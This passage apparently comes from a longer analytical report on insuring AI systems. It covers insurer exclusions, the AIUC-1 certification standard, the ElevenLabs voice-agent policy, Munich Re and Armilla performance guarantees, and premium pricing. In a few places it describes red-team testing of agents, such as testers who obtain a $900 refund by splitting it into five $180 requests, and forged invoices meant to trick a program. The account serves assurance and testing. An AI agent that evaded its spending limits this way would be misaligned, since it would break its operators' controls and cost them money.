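| Adequate premiums | A price that covers losses and is affordable | Uncertainty raises prices, especially for small firms |
| Coverage limits | Limits that customers find acceptable | Insurers hesitate to offer high ones |
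| Public policy | Consistency with social values | Some outputs are harmful or biased |
| Legal permissibility | Settled, compatible law | Copyright, liability and AI law are still changing |

*Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), the Geneva Association's summary of the research, lists the same three failures. CSIS gives them correctly in one place but elsewhere replaces average loss with loss frequency. The Geneva Association calls its verdicts subjective and offers them as a basis for discussion.

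An insurer can limit its worst-case loss on a single policy by capping what it pays, so the main difficulty is accumulation, where one fault leads to claims on many policies at once. A $1 million limit caps the payout for one customer's chatbot, however serious the failure. But if 10,000 customers with $1 million policies all rely on the same faulty model, the insurer could owe up to $10 billion.

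Lyons gives the example of a badly calibrated AI vision system on a production line that passes a whole run of defective goods, leading to thousands of claims instead of one. Such a system is not obviously generative, so the ISO endorsements might not exclude it, but Berkley's definition would clearly include it. The Geneva Association considers traditional AI of this kind relatively insurable.

In discussing average losses, CSIS cites a range from 812 Canadian dollars, for false information from Air Canada's chatbot, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. It attributes both to AI systems generating false content, but the Anthropic case concerned the use of copyrighted works in training. An insurer would have no reason to price that together with a chatbot's mistakes. Losses within one kind of use probably vary much less, although insurers have too little data to know.

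Lawsuits have added to insurers' worries. The cumulative number of US lawsuits involving generative AI grew by 978 per cent between 2021 and 2025, though a cumulative count cannot fall. A lawyer quoted by Insurance Journal says most AI litigation has concerned intellectual property, privacy, discrimination, consumer protection and securities. Little of it involves the bodily injury and property damage that CG 40 47 also excludes, so insurers seem to be acting partly on claims they expect in the future.

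Information asymmetry is the failure that evidence could most directly repair. The Lloyd's Market Association's *LMA survey maps underwriters' views of AI loss scenarios across key lines* (2026) gives the best account of how little insurers know. The association, which represents firms that underwrite at Lloyd's of London, the specialist insurance market, collected 144 responses in mid-2025, nearly all from underwriters. Many respondents found the questions hard to answer. The association explains that insurers often cannot tell whether a customer uses AI in its ordinary business and collect little data on AI use when they underwrite.

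The Geneva Association surveyed 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries. Over 90 per cent said they would value insurance for generative AI risks, and more than two-thirds would pay at least 10 per cent extra for it, a result the association calls surprisingly high. Companies that used AI heavily or had already suffered a severe failure were the most interested, which Carrier Management reports as a warning of adverse selection.

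Heavy use of AI alone need not cause that problem, because an insurer can ask about it and charge more, just as car insurers ask about mileage. The danger comes from what the insurer cannot see, such as whether a company tests its chatbot before every update.

### Do insurers regulate by withdrawing?

Gregory Allen's paper for CSIS argues that insurers have become the most important regulators of AI use in the United States, and that they are "regulating by withdrawal". With earlier technologies, insurers eventually offered customers a bargain in which they would provide cover in return for better safety practices. With AI, most insurers have taken only the first step, exclusion. Since many businesses cannot operate uninsured, CSIS reasons, an activity that nobody will insure is close to a prohibited one. (The paper's sponsor, the nonprofit Fathom, developed the system of licensed AI verifiers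 that the paper recommends.)

Treating an AI exclusion as a ban probably overstates its effect. A contractor with CG 40 47 in his policy still has liability insurance for everything else and can still show customers that he is insured. The exclusion would work like a ban only if customers or lenders began to require AI cover specifically.

Policyholders also have to notice a restriction before it can change their behaviour. In the Geneva Association survey, more than 60 per cent of medium and large companies believed that their existing insurance covered generative AI. Many may have been right, since the survey dates from early 2025, before the ISO forms existed, but they may not notice when their cover changes. Fenwick warns that insurers can narrow cover through revised definitions as well as conspicuous exclusions, and that customers may find out only when they claim.

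The exclusions don't seem to have deterred contractors from using AI so far. In a survey cited by Rosanes, the share reporting a measurable business impact from AI rose from 17 per cent in 2025 to 38 per cent in 2026, just as insurers were filing their exclusions. The exclusions therefore don't appear to have acted as a ban, though AI use might have grown faster without them.

The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think the worry about insurability is exaggerated or unwarranted. They note that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a dedicated market to develop as it did for cyber risk. CSIS accepts that recent products give this view some support but replies that shared incident data and independent verification would create the market years sooner, so the disagreement is largely about speed. Small firms have the most to lose from a delay.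 Rosanes reports that no state-approved product yet replaces the coverage the exclusions remove, whereas separate cyber policies were already on sale when ISO addressed cyber risk in CGL policies.

### Whether an exclusion creates demand for evidence

As with hacking exclusions, an insurer that excludes AI has little reason to ask for evidence before a loss. It also doesn't need to know when a customer changes models, because the exclusion applies to every version. A contractor who switches to a much more reliable system gets no credit. He could also lose cover if an update adds a generative feature to the estimating software he already uses.

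After a loss, the insurer starts looking for evidence, but only of whether AI contributed to the injury. The obvious place to look is the policyholder's own files. A contractor who saved a chatbot's beam calculation has given the insurer its best argument for refusing to pay, and he may have a better chance of being paid if he deleted it. Exclusions could therefore discourage companies from keeping the records that auditors and monitoring systems depend on.

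An exclusion also gives a company more reason to prevent AI losses, because the company must pay for them itself. This is the reverse of moral hazard, and it may lead the company to commission tests for its own benefit. The incentive is strongest for companies with substantial assets, because a contractor with only $50,000 loses the same $50,000 whether a claimant wins $400,000 or $4 million.

An insurer could also use the exclusion as a bargaining tool. Since the ISO endorsements are optional, an underwriter could tell the contractor that CG 40 47 will apply unless a qualified engineer checks every AI calculation. That condition would require evidence from the contractor. But customers can also get an exclusion removed by threatening to switch insurers, in which case the insurer learns nothing about their AI.

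Lam defends exclusions on the grounds that underwriters might otherwise refuse a customer altogether. This seems reasonable, since a contractor is better off with a policy that excludes AI than with none, but it supports narrow exclusions better than broad ones. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned of "real confusion and uncertainty" from a broad exclusion (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

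### Affirmative cover and the British market

Some insurers have begun to cover AI explicitly. CFC, a London specialist insurer, added explicit AI cover to seven product lines in June 2026, according to CSIS. In September it did the same for its intellectual property policy, after a similar move by Beazley (McGee, 2026, *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*).

Beazley's underwriters now make cover conditional on a customer's answers to structured questions about how it governs its AI. These answers have the weaknesses of any questionnaire, but an insurer that asks every applicant the same questions and then pays their claims can learn which answers predict losses.

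Companies can get cover more easily if they have evidence to show an underwriter. In October 2024, the insurer AXA XL introduced an endorsement to its cyber policies for customers' own generative AI projects. It covers tampering with training data, negligent failure to obtain rights to use material, and breaches of the EU's AI Act. The Geneva Association says the endorsement may not help a business that only uses a service such as ChatGPT. CSIS explains that an underwriter can check how a company trained and tested its own model, but can learn much less from a customer that uses another company's model and cannot inspect it. Most small businesses are customers of this kind.

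The Geneva Association suggests that insurers could require model audits, independent certification and incident reports as policy terms. It also passes on a warning from the Japanese insurer Tokio Marine that AI certification is immature, and that models change so much that it is hard to know when to assess them. AIUC-1, a standard that AIUC ties to its own insurance, is meant to address both problems.

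Some British insurers are moving towards explicit cover while US insurers remain focused on exclusions, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*. One reason may be that London underwriters find the risk more familiar. The Lloyd's Market Association compares a professional's reliance on AI with reliance on junior staff, who also make mistakes in tax calculations and legal research. On that view, an accountant's policy should cover bad advice whether a person or an AI drafted it, and the main difference with AI is scale.

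A London policy that excludes all cyber losses may also exclude AI losses without mentioning them, because the association's model cyber clauses define a computer system broadly enough to include AI. To address silent cyber cover, Lloyd's required its insurers, from 2019, to state whether each policy covered or excluded cyber losses, and CSIS recommends the same for AI. Customers would then know whether their policies covered AI losses, but an insurer could comply without asking them for any evidence.

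Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, of the law firm Slaughter and May, report that some insurers are considering basing cover and prices on how well a company governs its AI. This would directly reward companies for evidence of good governance, but underwriters would need to collect much more of that evidence. In the Lloyd's survey, 89 per cent of those who considered faulty professional advice thought that customers' safeguards were adequate. That is at most 17 people, because no scenario drew more than 19 responses, and their firms held very little data on those safeguards.

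## AIUC-1, a certification standard tied to insurance

An underwriter who wants better evidence than a questionnaire needs somebody to test the customer's AI. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, offers both to do the testing and to arrange the insurance. It launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors (Fortune, 2025) and had raised $40 million by September 2026 (Neely, 2026, *AIUC $40m*). Its standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, has a similar purpose to the early standards of Underwriters Laboratories, except that AIUC also sells the insurance.

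### What the standard requires

AIUC-1 contains more than 50 mandatory and optional controls in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. The voice-AI company ElevenLabs notes in its guide to the standard that reliability has only four requirements.

The first, D001, calls for safeguards against hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact. According to wording quoted by Prediction Guard, an auditor looks for "code or configuration showing groundedness validation", meaning software that compares an answer with the documents it should be based on. D002 requires a test of whether the agent still hallucinates. myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations*, which reproduces the requirement, lists it as mandatory for agents that produce text or speech. The company must appoint outside experts to run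 the test at least every three months. D003 requires restrictions on what the agent can do with tools such as payment systems, and D004 requires a test of those restrictions.

Other quarterly tests check for harmful answers, such as biased, deceptive or high-risk advice, and for answers outside the agent's job, according to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body that issues a rival standard, says an auditor reviews the company's operational, legal and technical controls again every year.

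AIUC runs the technical tests itself and accredits the firms that do the audits. Schellman was the first firm it accredited, and Sensiba has provisional accreditation. Sensiba says an auditor must examine the agent's production code, configuration and logs, which is far more than most cyber insurers ask to see.

AIUC revises the standard every quarter. In January 2026 it changed dozens of requirements and added many controls for voice agents, according to *AIUC-1 Explained*, a guide from Mindgard, which sells AI security testing. Frequent revision keeps the requirements current, but certificates issued at different times can cover different requirements. For example, an auditor who certified a voice agent in December 2025 could not have applied the new voice controls.

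### One agent from application to policy

AIUC's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a response to an international consultation on AI in finance, gives the example of an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund. Suppose a retailer wants to insure its refund agent, which is allowed to pay up to $200 per request.

The retailer first decides which agent to certify. According to a guide on the Cloud Security Alliance website, its safeguards are then compared with the standard, and AIUC's staff help it fill the gaps. For the refund agent, the retailer would need to show the settings that control which payment tools the agent can use, the limits on transactions, and a record of each payment. The retailer could also have a person approve sensitive payments, but AIUC treats that as a supplemental control.

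AIUC then tries to make the agent misbehave. Suppose its testers obtain a $900 refund by splitting it into five requests of $180. The retailer adds a daily limit for each customer, and AIUC repeats the attack. The report describes the finding, the repair, the retest and any remaining risk. An accredited auditor then examines the evidence and decides whether the retailer meets the standard.

All this takes roughly four to ten weeks, according to *AIUC-1 Certification* by Fin, which makes a customer service agent. The certificate lasts 12 months, provided the certified agent undergoes quarterly tests.

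The retailer can now apply for a policy, but the underwriter still has to assess the risks of its particular agent. Trout and colleagues point out that a certified agent that trades shares poses very different risks from one that summarises documents for a law firm. An underwriter would want to know how many refunds the retailer's agent pays and what else it is authorised to do.

If the retailer switches to a new model the day after a quarterly test, almost three months could pass before anyone independent tests the new version. In the consultation, AIUC advised financial institutions that changes to the model, prompts, tools, permissions or intended use should trigger a reassessment of whatever they affect. The AIUC-1 requirement on hallucination testing, however, sets only a calendar interval.

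Mindgard also reports that AIUC has published no procedure or grace period for agents that fail a quarterly test. Trout and colleagues suggest two rounds of auditing with time to fix problems in between. Companies that still hadn't fixed the problem would then face a change in premium or lose their cover at renewal.

### The ElevenLabs policy

On 11 February 2026, ElevenLabs (2026) announced that it was the first company with an AIUC-1-backed insurance policy for AI voice agents. Businesses use more than three million agents on its platform for work such as customer support and sales.

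ElevenLabs's agents underwent 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories, an average of about 417 per category. The company says the tests confirmed the agents' robustness, but it has not said how many they failed, before or after repairs. Even if the agents handled 417 ordinary calls without failing, their true failure rate could still be 0.7 per cent. The testers also chose difficult cases on purpose, so the results are a poor guide to how often the agents will fail.

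ElevenLabs says the cover comes from "leading insurers" but doesn't name them. Mindgard, relying on unnamed media reports, says that AIUC is a managing general agent and that Beazley is one of the insurers carrying the risk on its policies. A managing general agent designs and sells policies on behalf of an insurer. Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, the notes to a podcast with AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani, mentions insurance through Lloyd's of London. These sources don't establish who would pay a claim from ElevenLabs.

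ElevenLabs also has not disclosed the premium or the limit. AIUC advertised policies covering up to $50 million in losses when it launched, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*, but ElevenLabs may have bought much less coverage. Even a $50 million limit, if shared by all three million agents, would come to under $17 per agent.

ElevenLabs' insurance may not cover every agent its customers deploy. Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance* describes a policy for these agents. But ElevenLabs also tells customers that agents built on its platform are "up to 75% of the way towards certification", so customers evidently have to certify their own agents separately. One customer did this in four weeks for an agent that answers property inquiries. It is hard to tell from the announcement whether a customer whose agent is uncertified has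 any protection.

The policy wording is the most important missing document. According to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), the policy covers leaked data and financial loss from hallucinations. But Trout and colleagues, several of whom work for AIUC, recommend that insurers exclude losses from failures in an upstream foundation model, such as hallucinations. If the ElevenLabs policy contains this exclusion, the insurer could refuse to pay for a false answer by blaming the model rather than the way ElevenLabs or its customer set up the agent. Trout and colleagues concede that the two causes are often impossible to tell apart without proper logs.

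### How four standards deal with hallucination

Trout and colleagues compare AIUC-1 with three other documents. ISO/IEC 42001, from the International Organization for Standardization (unrelated to the Insurance Services Office), covers how a company manages AI in general. The AI Risk Management Framework, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is voluntary guidance. STAR for AI, from the Cloud Security Alliance, focuses on cybersecurity.

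The table shows what each requires on hallucination. The audit details for ISO/IEC 42001 come from the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, and those for STAR for AI come from its *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)*.

| Standard | First issued | What it requires on hallucination | Who checks, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 2023 | Nothing specific; the company must define and document how it verifies its systems | An accredited body audits in two stages, then annually during a three-year certificate |
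| NIST framework | 2023 | Nothing mandatory; it names "confabulations" as a risk and recommends ways to measure and reduce them | Nobody |
| STAR for AI | 2025 | A general control on invalid outputs, with no set method | An independent auditor, at least every 12 months |
| AIUC-1 | 2025 | Specific safeguards, plus tests by outsiders | AIUC tests quarterly; an auditor it accredits reviews the controls annually |

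Suppose a retailer's chatbot invents a refund policy. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would check whether the retailer had a plan for testing the chatbot and followed it. If the plan never mentioned invented policies, the retailer might still pass. An AIUC-1 auditor would look for a filter to catch such answers. The retailer would have a recent test report showing how well the filter worked.

AIUC-1 looks best on this example partly because hallucination is one of its specialities. It would do worse if the chatbot failed because of a fault at its model supplier, since AIUC-1 has no controls for upstream model or cloud providers. It also does little about the accumulation risk from shared suppliers. STAR for AI covers security across the whole AI supply chain.

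ISO/IEC 42001 has its own advantages. It applies to almost any AI system and will probably need revision only every five years or so, while a company certified against AIUC-1 has to keep up with new requirements every quarter. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* advises buyers to check for both certifications, because AIUC-1 covers the agent and ISO/IEC 42001 covers the management around it.

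### Requiring a process and requiring a score

A process-based standard requires a company to have a safeguard or procedure, while a performance-based standard requires its system to reach a certain result. Trout and colleagues compare the first to asking whether a car has brakes and the second to asking whether it can stop within a given distance.

Suppose two companies each run a chatbot that answers 100,000 questions a year, and both have a filter against hallucinations. The first chatbot answers one question in 50 falsely, or 2,000 a year, and the second one in 5,000, or 20 a year. Both companies meet a requirement to have a filter, but only the second would meet a standard that allowed at most one false answer in 500.

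A required score has drawbacks too. Companies can tune a system to the test, and the requirement gives them no reason to improve an agent that already passes. The right score also depends on the job. One wrong answer in 500 might be acceptable for questions about a shop's opening hours but unacceptable for questions about drug doses. Testing the agent also reveals little about whether anyone at the company would notice a serious failure and switch it off. An auditor has to examine the company's procedures to assess that.

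AIUC-1's requirement D002, in a copy from April 2026, calls for a report with the testing method, the findings and a timetable for repairs, but it sets no maximum hallucination rate. Read literally, it would allow a company whose chatbot was wrong once in 50 answers to comply by testing the chatbot every quarter and documenting its efforts to improve. Trout and colleagues classify AIUC-1 as the only performance-based standard of the four because certification "requires meeting certain benchmarks", but the text of D002 does not support this.

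According to the podcast notes, a company either passes or fails the adversarial tests, so AIUC may apply a pass mark when it runs them. But the requirement gives no pass mark for hallucinations, so a buyer can't tell from the certificate alone how often the chatbot is wrong. Buyers would do better to ask for the latest test report.

AIUC-1 emphasizes testing, but Zeltser warns that documentation alone can satisfy some of the judgement-based controls in its safety and society areas.

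### What a certificate is worth in court

A certificate counts for little in a US negligence case under the Hand formula, which compares the cost of a further precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent. Suppose a bookkeeping firm uses a certified agent to pay its clients' bills. Having a person approve large payments would cost $30,000 a year and prevent a 5 per cent annual chance of a $1 million loss to a client. The expected loss is $50,000 a year, so the firm would be negligent under the formula if it skipped the approval. Its certificate would not change this calculation, since AIUC-1 makes human approval optional.

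In a lawsuit, the firm's test reports could matter more than its certificate. The firm's lawyers can present it as careful if the reports show that it found a weakness and fixed it within a week. But if the same weakness appears in three quarterly reports in a row, the client's lawyers will want to show those reports to the jury.

Courts may also pay more attention to NIST's AI framework than to AIUC-1 or ISO/IEC 42001. Trout and colleagues base this forecast on cybersecurity, where US courts deciding what security was reasonable rarely refer to the international standard ISO 27001 and usually turn to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, apparently because courts and plaintiffs prefer free public documents, especially from a US government body. The forecast relies on an analogy, but it is sensible because a lawyer who cites NIST doesn't have to explain to a jury why a company that sells insurance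 should define reasonable care.

AIUC-1 may still be useful in court, because AIUC has mapped the standard's requirements to NIST's framework. For instance, NIST recommends measuring confabulation, and a company could use its AIUC-1 test reports to show that it did.

Legislators could give certificates more weight in court. Connecticut passed a law in 2026 that creates a pilot scheme for up to five private verification organisations, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Their certification would help companies defend themselves in court without fully protecting them from liability. A Californian bill, SB 813, would have let AI developers earn full protection, but it failed. Trout and colleagues see a risk that such laws lock in a standard that is premature, slow to change or easy to game. That risk seems greater with full protection,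 because a court could not hold a certified developer liable even if the standard was poor.

### One company as author, tester and seller of insurance

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this to credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when agencies gave inflated ratings to the companies that paid them. The comparison is awkward for AIUC because, according to TBPN Digest, it modelled its standard partly on Moody's ratings.

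The company seeking the certificate also picks its auditor and, since AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", decides which agent and which tools the auditor will examine. A retailer could certify a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours, leave out the agent that pays refunds, and still display the certificate on its website. Zeltser therefore advises buyers to check which model versions, tools and data the audit covered.

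Another problem is that AIUC helps with repairs and then tests the safeguards it helped to design. It may miss the same flaws the designers missed, and failing the agent would reflect badly on its own advice. The accredited auditor offers some protection but depends on AIUC for its accreditation.

Companies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001 also choose and pay their auditor, but the certifying bodies answer to outside accreditors, while AIUC has no equivalent body above it. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, includes rules on impartiality and conflicts of interest, according to iTeh Standards.

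AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on a lax standard, because failures by certified agents lead to insurance claims. This is a better answer than most certifiers can give, since an ordinary auditor that passes a dangerous agent keeps its fee and may suffer only some embarrassment. The Institute for Law & AI makes a similar argument for compulsory liability insurance, under which insurers would risk their own capital on their assessments of AI developers.

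But the capital behind AIUC's policies belongs mostly or entirely to other insurers, if Mindgard's account is right. Suppose AIUC sells policies with $10 million in premiums for an insurer and keeps a 20 per cent commission. If claims reach $15 million, the insurer loses $7 million while AIUC still earns $2 million. AIUC might forfeit a bonus that depends on low claims, and the insurer might refuse to work with it again. AIUC still has less to lose than an insurer that pays the claims itself, and any losses may not come for several years. A start-up that needs to show investors rapid growth could be tempted to certify more customers even if that led to more claims later.

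The reply also fails where no insurance pays out. A company can get certified without buying a policy, and then a lax certificate costs AIUC nothing in claims. The insurer also pays nothing for losses above the policy limit or within an exclusion, however much harm they do.

Even an insurer that pays every claim has an incentive to reduce claims rather than harm. Trout (2026) wrote *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* while a research fellow at AIUC. He accepts that liability insurers sometimes find lawyers a safer investment than safety measures, and thinks only public policy, such as transparency rules, can fix this.

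The insurers that carry the risk are probably the best check on AIUC. They could demand the full test results, commission their own tests on a sample of certified agents, and withdraw if the two sets of results differed. Whether any of them does so is not public.

The conflict extends to the comparison of standards by Trout and colleagues. They disclose that three of them work for AIUC, although the title page lists four. *The standard for AI agent security, safety and reliability* (aiuc1.pages.dev) also lists the second author, Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford, as a contributor to AIUC-1. To limit bias, Trout and colleagues judged all four standards on the same points, used only the published texts, and had other co-authors review the section. They also call AIUC-1 rigid, burdensome and "something of a moving target".

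These precautions seem to have worked fairly well, since readers can check most of the comparison. The main exception is the claim that AIUC-1 is performance-based, which is also the claim that most favours AIUC.

### Whether certification reduces losses

There is no published evidence yet that AIUC-1 certification leads to fewer or smaller losses. The ElevenLabs policy began only in February 2026, and neither AIUC nor its insurers have released claims figures. The cyber insurers' loss ratios that Trout and colleagues rely on involve neither AI agents nor AIUC-1.

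Insurers may need years of claims data to learn whether certification reduces claims. Suppose 4 per cent of uncertified agents lead to a claim each year, and certification halves that to 2 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting even this large effect, an insurer would need to follow about 1,100 agents in each group for a year. It would also have to insure uncertified agents on similar terms, which defeats the purpose of requiring a certificate. Companies that volunteer for certification may also be more careful to begin with, so a lower claim rate among them might not be due to certification.

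AIUC could use its own tests to learn sooner whether the repairs made for certification also protect agents against new attacks. It could try a set of new attacks on agents that different customers have built on the same platform, such as ElevenLabs, including some that are certified and some still waiting for their first assessment. If the certified agents failed as often as the others, their repairs probably fixed only the weaknesses that earlier testers happened to find.

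## Performance guarantees and pricing from test results

A performance guarantee sets a minimum level of performance for an AI system and entitles the buyer to payment if the system falls below it. This gives the buyer a better idea of how often an agent is wrong than an AIUC-1 certificate, which does not include an error rate. The supplier usually gives the guarantee and then buys insurance against having to pay. Munich Re, a large German reinsurer, has sold this insurance since 2018 under the name aiSure.

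### What Munich Re and Armilla promise

Under an aiSure guarantee, the underwriter and the supplier agree on how to measure performance and on a threshold. Munich Re's *Insuring Generative AI* gives the example of a supplier that guarantees its model will catch at least 99 per cent of fraudulent transactions. Suppose a shop faces 10,000 fraudulent payments a year, averaging $80 each, and the model catches only 97 per cent. It misses 300 payments, worth $24,000, which is 200 more than the guarantee allows. The contract has to specify whether the shop gets back all $24,000 or only the $16,000 lost on those 200.

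The shop doesn't need to show that anyone was negligent. According to Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions*, aiSure can pay even if no one is legally liable, which should make a claim much quicker than a lawsuit.

Munich Re also insures companies that rely on their own AI. Its *Insure the performance of your Artificial Intelligence solutions* describes a bank that replaces its property valuers with a model, and a policy that pays if the model makes a mistake that a human valuer would not have made. That threshold seems hard to apply, since somebody has to decide how a human would have valued a house that only the model assessed.

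Armilla, a managing general agent that works with Lloyd's underwriters, sells a warranty and a liability policy. The warranty pays if a supplier's system misses the performance figures in a contract, according to Armilla's *AI Insurance Tailored to Your Needs*. The liability policy pays when third parties claim for harm the AI caused. Armilla's *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance* gives the policy's limits as $25 million per customer and $5 million per model.

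One80 Intermediaries' *AI Software Performance Warranty Sample Term Sheet* (2024) describes a modest early version of the warranty. The premium was 3 to 5 per cent of the buyer's subscription, Armilla's assessment cost $10,000 to $20,000, and the warranty could pay at most the model's annual cost. A bank with a $200,000 subscription would have paid a premium of $6,000 to $10,000. If a faulty model then cost the bank $3 million, it could have recovered at most $200,000.

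The warranty also excluded several likely causes of failure: deliberate attacks on the model, supplier changes that altered its performance, and buyer data that were incomplete or misleading compared with the data Armilla had tested. According to the term sheet, Armilla was "only warranting the effectiveness and accuracy" of its own verification, which makes the product seem more like a guarantee of the test than of the model.

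US law gives suppliers another reason to keep warranties narrow. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) advises companies to exclude chance events outside their control from their AI warranties if they don't want the warranties treated as insurance. A sudden change in customers' data is often such an event, so a supplier that followed this advice could leave its customers unprotected against one of the main causes of declining model performance.

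### What the insurer needs to see

Munich Re's staff first review how the supplier built, monitors and updates the model, including whether the training data were representative. They then use records of the model's past performance to estimate how likely it is to miss the threshold. Munich Re charges lower premiums for more robust models.

Generative AI needs more preparation because its answers can be wrong in many ways. Munich Re wants the supplier to choose a single task, restrict the inputs, and define what counts as a false or harmful answer. The tests should cover the whole range of inputs, or at least a representative sample. The supplier helps Munich Re develop the tests used to judge its own product. Munich Re has a strong incentive to reject tests that are too easy because it pays the claims, while a managing general agent such as Armilla has less to lose.

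Many suppliers build on a foundation model that another company can update without warning. In that case Munich Re requires closer monitoring, and it may pause the guarantee, move the threshold or change the fee if the foundation model gets worse. The head of AI underwriting at Mosaic, a specialist insurer that sells cover with aiSure, says in the Royal Gazette that Mosaic sets the threshold separately for each model and each guarantee.

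### An insured mortgage-screening tool

MKIII, a company with 11 employees, supplies US credit unions and community banks with a model that predicts which borrowers will default. The model uses over 4,000 variables per borrower, and MKIII trained it on more than 5 million loan records, according to Munich Re's *Case Study*. One person spends three hours a day reviewing borderline cases, and the model handles the others.

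Armilla (2025) says it evaluated the model's performance, fairness and robustness, then issued a warranty that pays for verified losses if accuracy falls below the thresholds it had checked. Munich Re covers losses that MKIII incurs from inaccurate predictions. CSIS writes that Munich Re itself evaluated the tool, so the model may have been assessed twice.

The insurance pays for "excess errors", meaning defaults beyond the number predicted that result from the model's mistakes. Lucas writes in *AI makes mistakes?* that it does not pay for defaults caused by interest rates, the wider economy or new regulation. Separating these causes could be difficult. Suppose the model predicts 20 defaults among 1,000 loans, and 35 borrowers default during a recession. If defaults on similar loans elsewhere were 50 per cent higher than expected, the recession would explain ten of the extra 15, leaving five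 for the insurer. At $50,000 per default, the insurer would owe $250,000 instead of $750,000 for all 15. Public descriptions of the cover do not explain how the insurers would make this calculation.

They also differ on what the insurance covers. Munich Re's *aiSure* lists data drift and "shifts in borrower behavior" among the causes of loss covered for MKIII. Borrowers' behaviour often shifts because the economy does, so a lender and its insurer could easily disagree about a claim in a recession.

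Lenders use the insurance to reduce the capital they hold against their loans, which MKIII's co-founder calls its main value. A lender that does this and then loses a dispute over what caused the defaults would have less capital to cover its losses and no insurance payout.

Another difficulty is that a borrower can default years after the lender approves the mortgage, whereas a shop usually learns of a fraudulent payment within weeks or months. A mortgage insurer may have to renew the policy several times before it knows how accurate the model's first predictions were.

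### What different tests contribute to a price

Trout and colleagues describe four kinds of technical test that underwriters can use. The table applies them to an invented program that reads invoices and chooses which account to charge.

| Test | What a tester might do | What the underwriter learns |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Run the underlying model on a standard set of questions | How the model compares with others |
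| Performance evaluation | Give the program 2,000 typical invoices and count the errors | How often losses are likely to occur |
| Red teaming | Forge invoices designed to trick the program | How large a loss could be |
| Fault injection, or chaos testing | Corrupt the data that another program sends to it | Whether a small fault spreads or the system contains it |

Benchmarks are the least useful test results for pricing a particular product, because they leave out its safeguards and users. They are also becoming less useful for comparing models. An analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, cited by CSIS, found that the best models score near the maximum on public benchmarks and that developers restrict access to some of those models. Insurers therefore struggle to evaluate them at all.

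A performance evaluation is the closest substitute for a record of past claims. Trout and colleagues point out that it measures the current system, whereas claims data describe older ones. It also distinguishes between products that share a foundation model but can fail at very different rates.

Red-team results measure how often attacks succeed when testers try them. If testers fool the invoice program in 30 of 100 attempts, that doesn't mean it will mishandle 30 per cent of invoices. Munich Re suggests using the success rate of simulated attacks to estimate how often privacy breaches will occur, but the insurer would also need to know how often real attackers will try, which can't be learned from testing the program.

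### The premium formula

Trout and colleagues combine this evidence in a schematic formula:

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system specifications × sector × accumulation loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

**Severity** is the cost of an incident. Insurers can estimate it from past AI incidents, from similar mistakes by human employees, and from red teaming. **Probability** is the chance of an incident each time someone uses the system. Insurers estimate it mainly from performance evaluations until there are enough claims. **Exposure** is the amount of use. Insurers often use a company's revenue as a rough guide, but Trout and colleagues prefer a direct count of calls to the model, much as some car insurers record how far a customer drives.

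Multiplying these three gives the expected loss. The other terms in the top line adjust it. **System specifications** raise or lower the price according to features such as safeguards and human oversight, and fault injection could help set this adjustment. **Sector** is included because the same mistake may cost more in banking than in stock control. **Accumulation loading** is an extra charge for accumulation risk.

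Dividing by 1 minus the profit margin makes the margin a share of the premium. With a 30 per cent margin, the insurer expects to pay out 70 cents of each dollar it collects. The formula has no separate term for salaries, commissions or testing, so the margin would have to cover those too.

### Pricing an invented guarantee

Suppose the supplier of the invoice program guarantees an error rate of at most 3 per cent over 100,000 invoices, and the insurer pays $200 for each error above that limit. All the figures are invented. In a performance evaluation, the program makes 40 errors on 2,000 invoices, a rate of 2 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1.5 to 2.7 per cent.

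Based on the test results alone, the guarantee should cost almost nothing. Even at an error rate of 2.7 per cent, the program would make about 2,700 errors, and the insurer pays only after 3,000. Chance would typically move the total by only about 50. The true error rate might be above 3 per cent if the program did unusually well in the test by chance, but this possibility adds only about $100 to the expected payout.

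Now suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the invoices change and the error rate rises to 5 per cent for the whole year. The program would make 5,000 errors, 2,000 more than the guarantee allows, and the insurer would owe $400,000. The expected payout is 5 per cent of that, or $20,000. With a 30 per cent margin and no other adjustments, the premium is $20,000 ÷ 0.7, or about $28,600.

Almost all of the premium comes from a risk the test did not measure. Testing 20,000 invoices instead of 2,000 would narrow the interval to about 1.8 to 2.2 per cent but barely affect the premium. If the chance of a change were 10 per cent instead of 5, the premium would double.

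The example also shows that applying the formula to an average error rate can underprice a guarantee. The program's average error rate, allowing for the possible change, is 2.15 per cent. An underwriter who compared that with the 3 per cent threshold would expect no payout and might charge nothing. For a guarantee with a threshold, the insurer has to calculate the payout in each scenario and then average the payouts.

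### Why drift is hard to price

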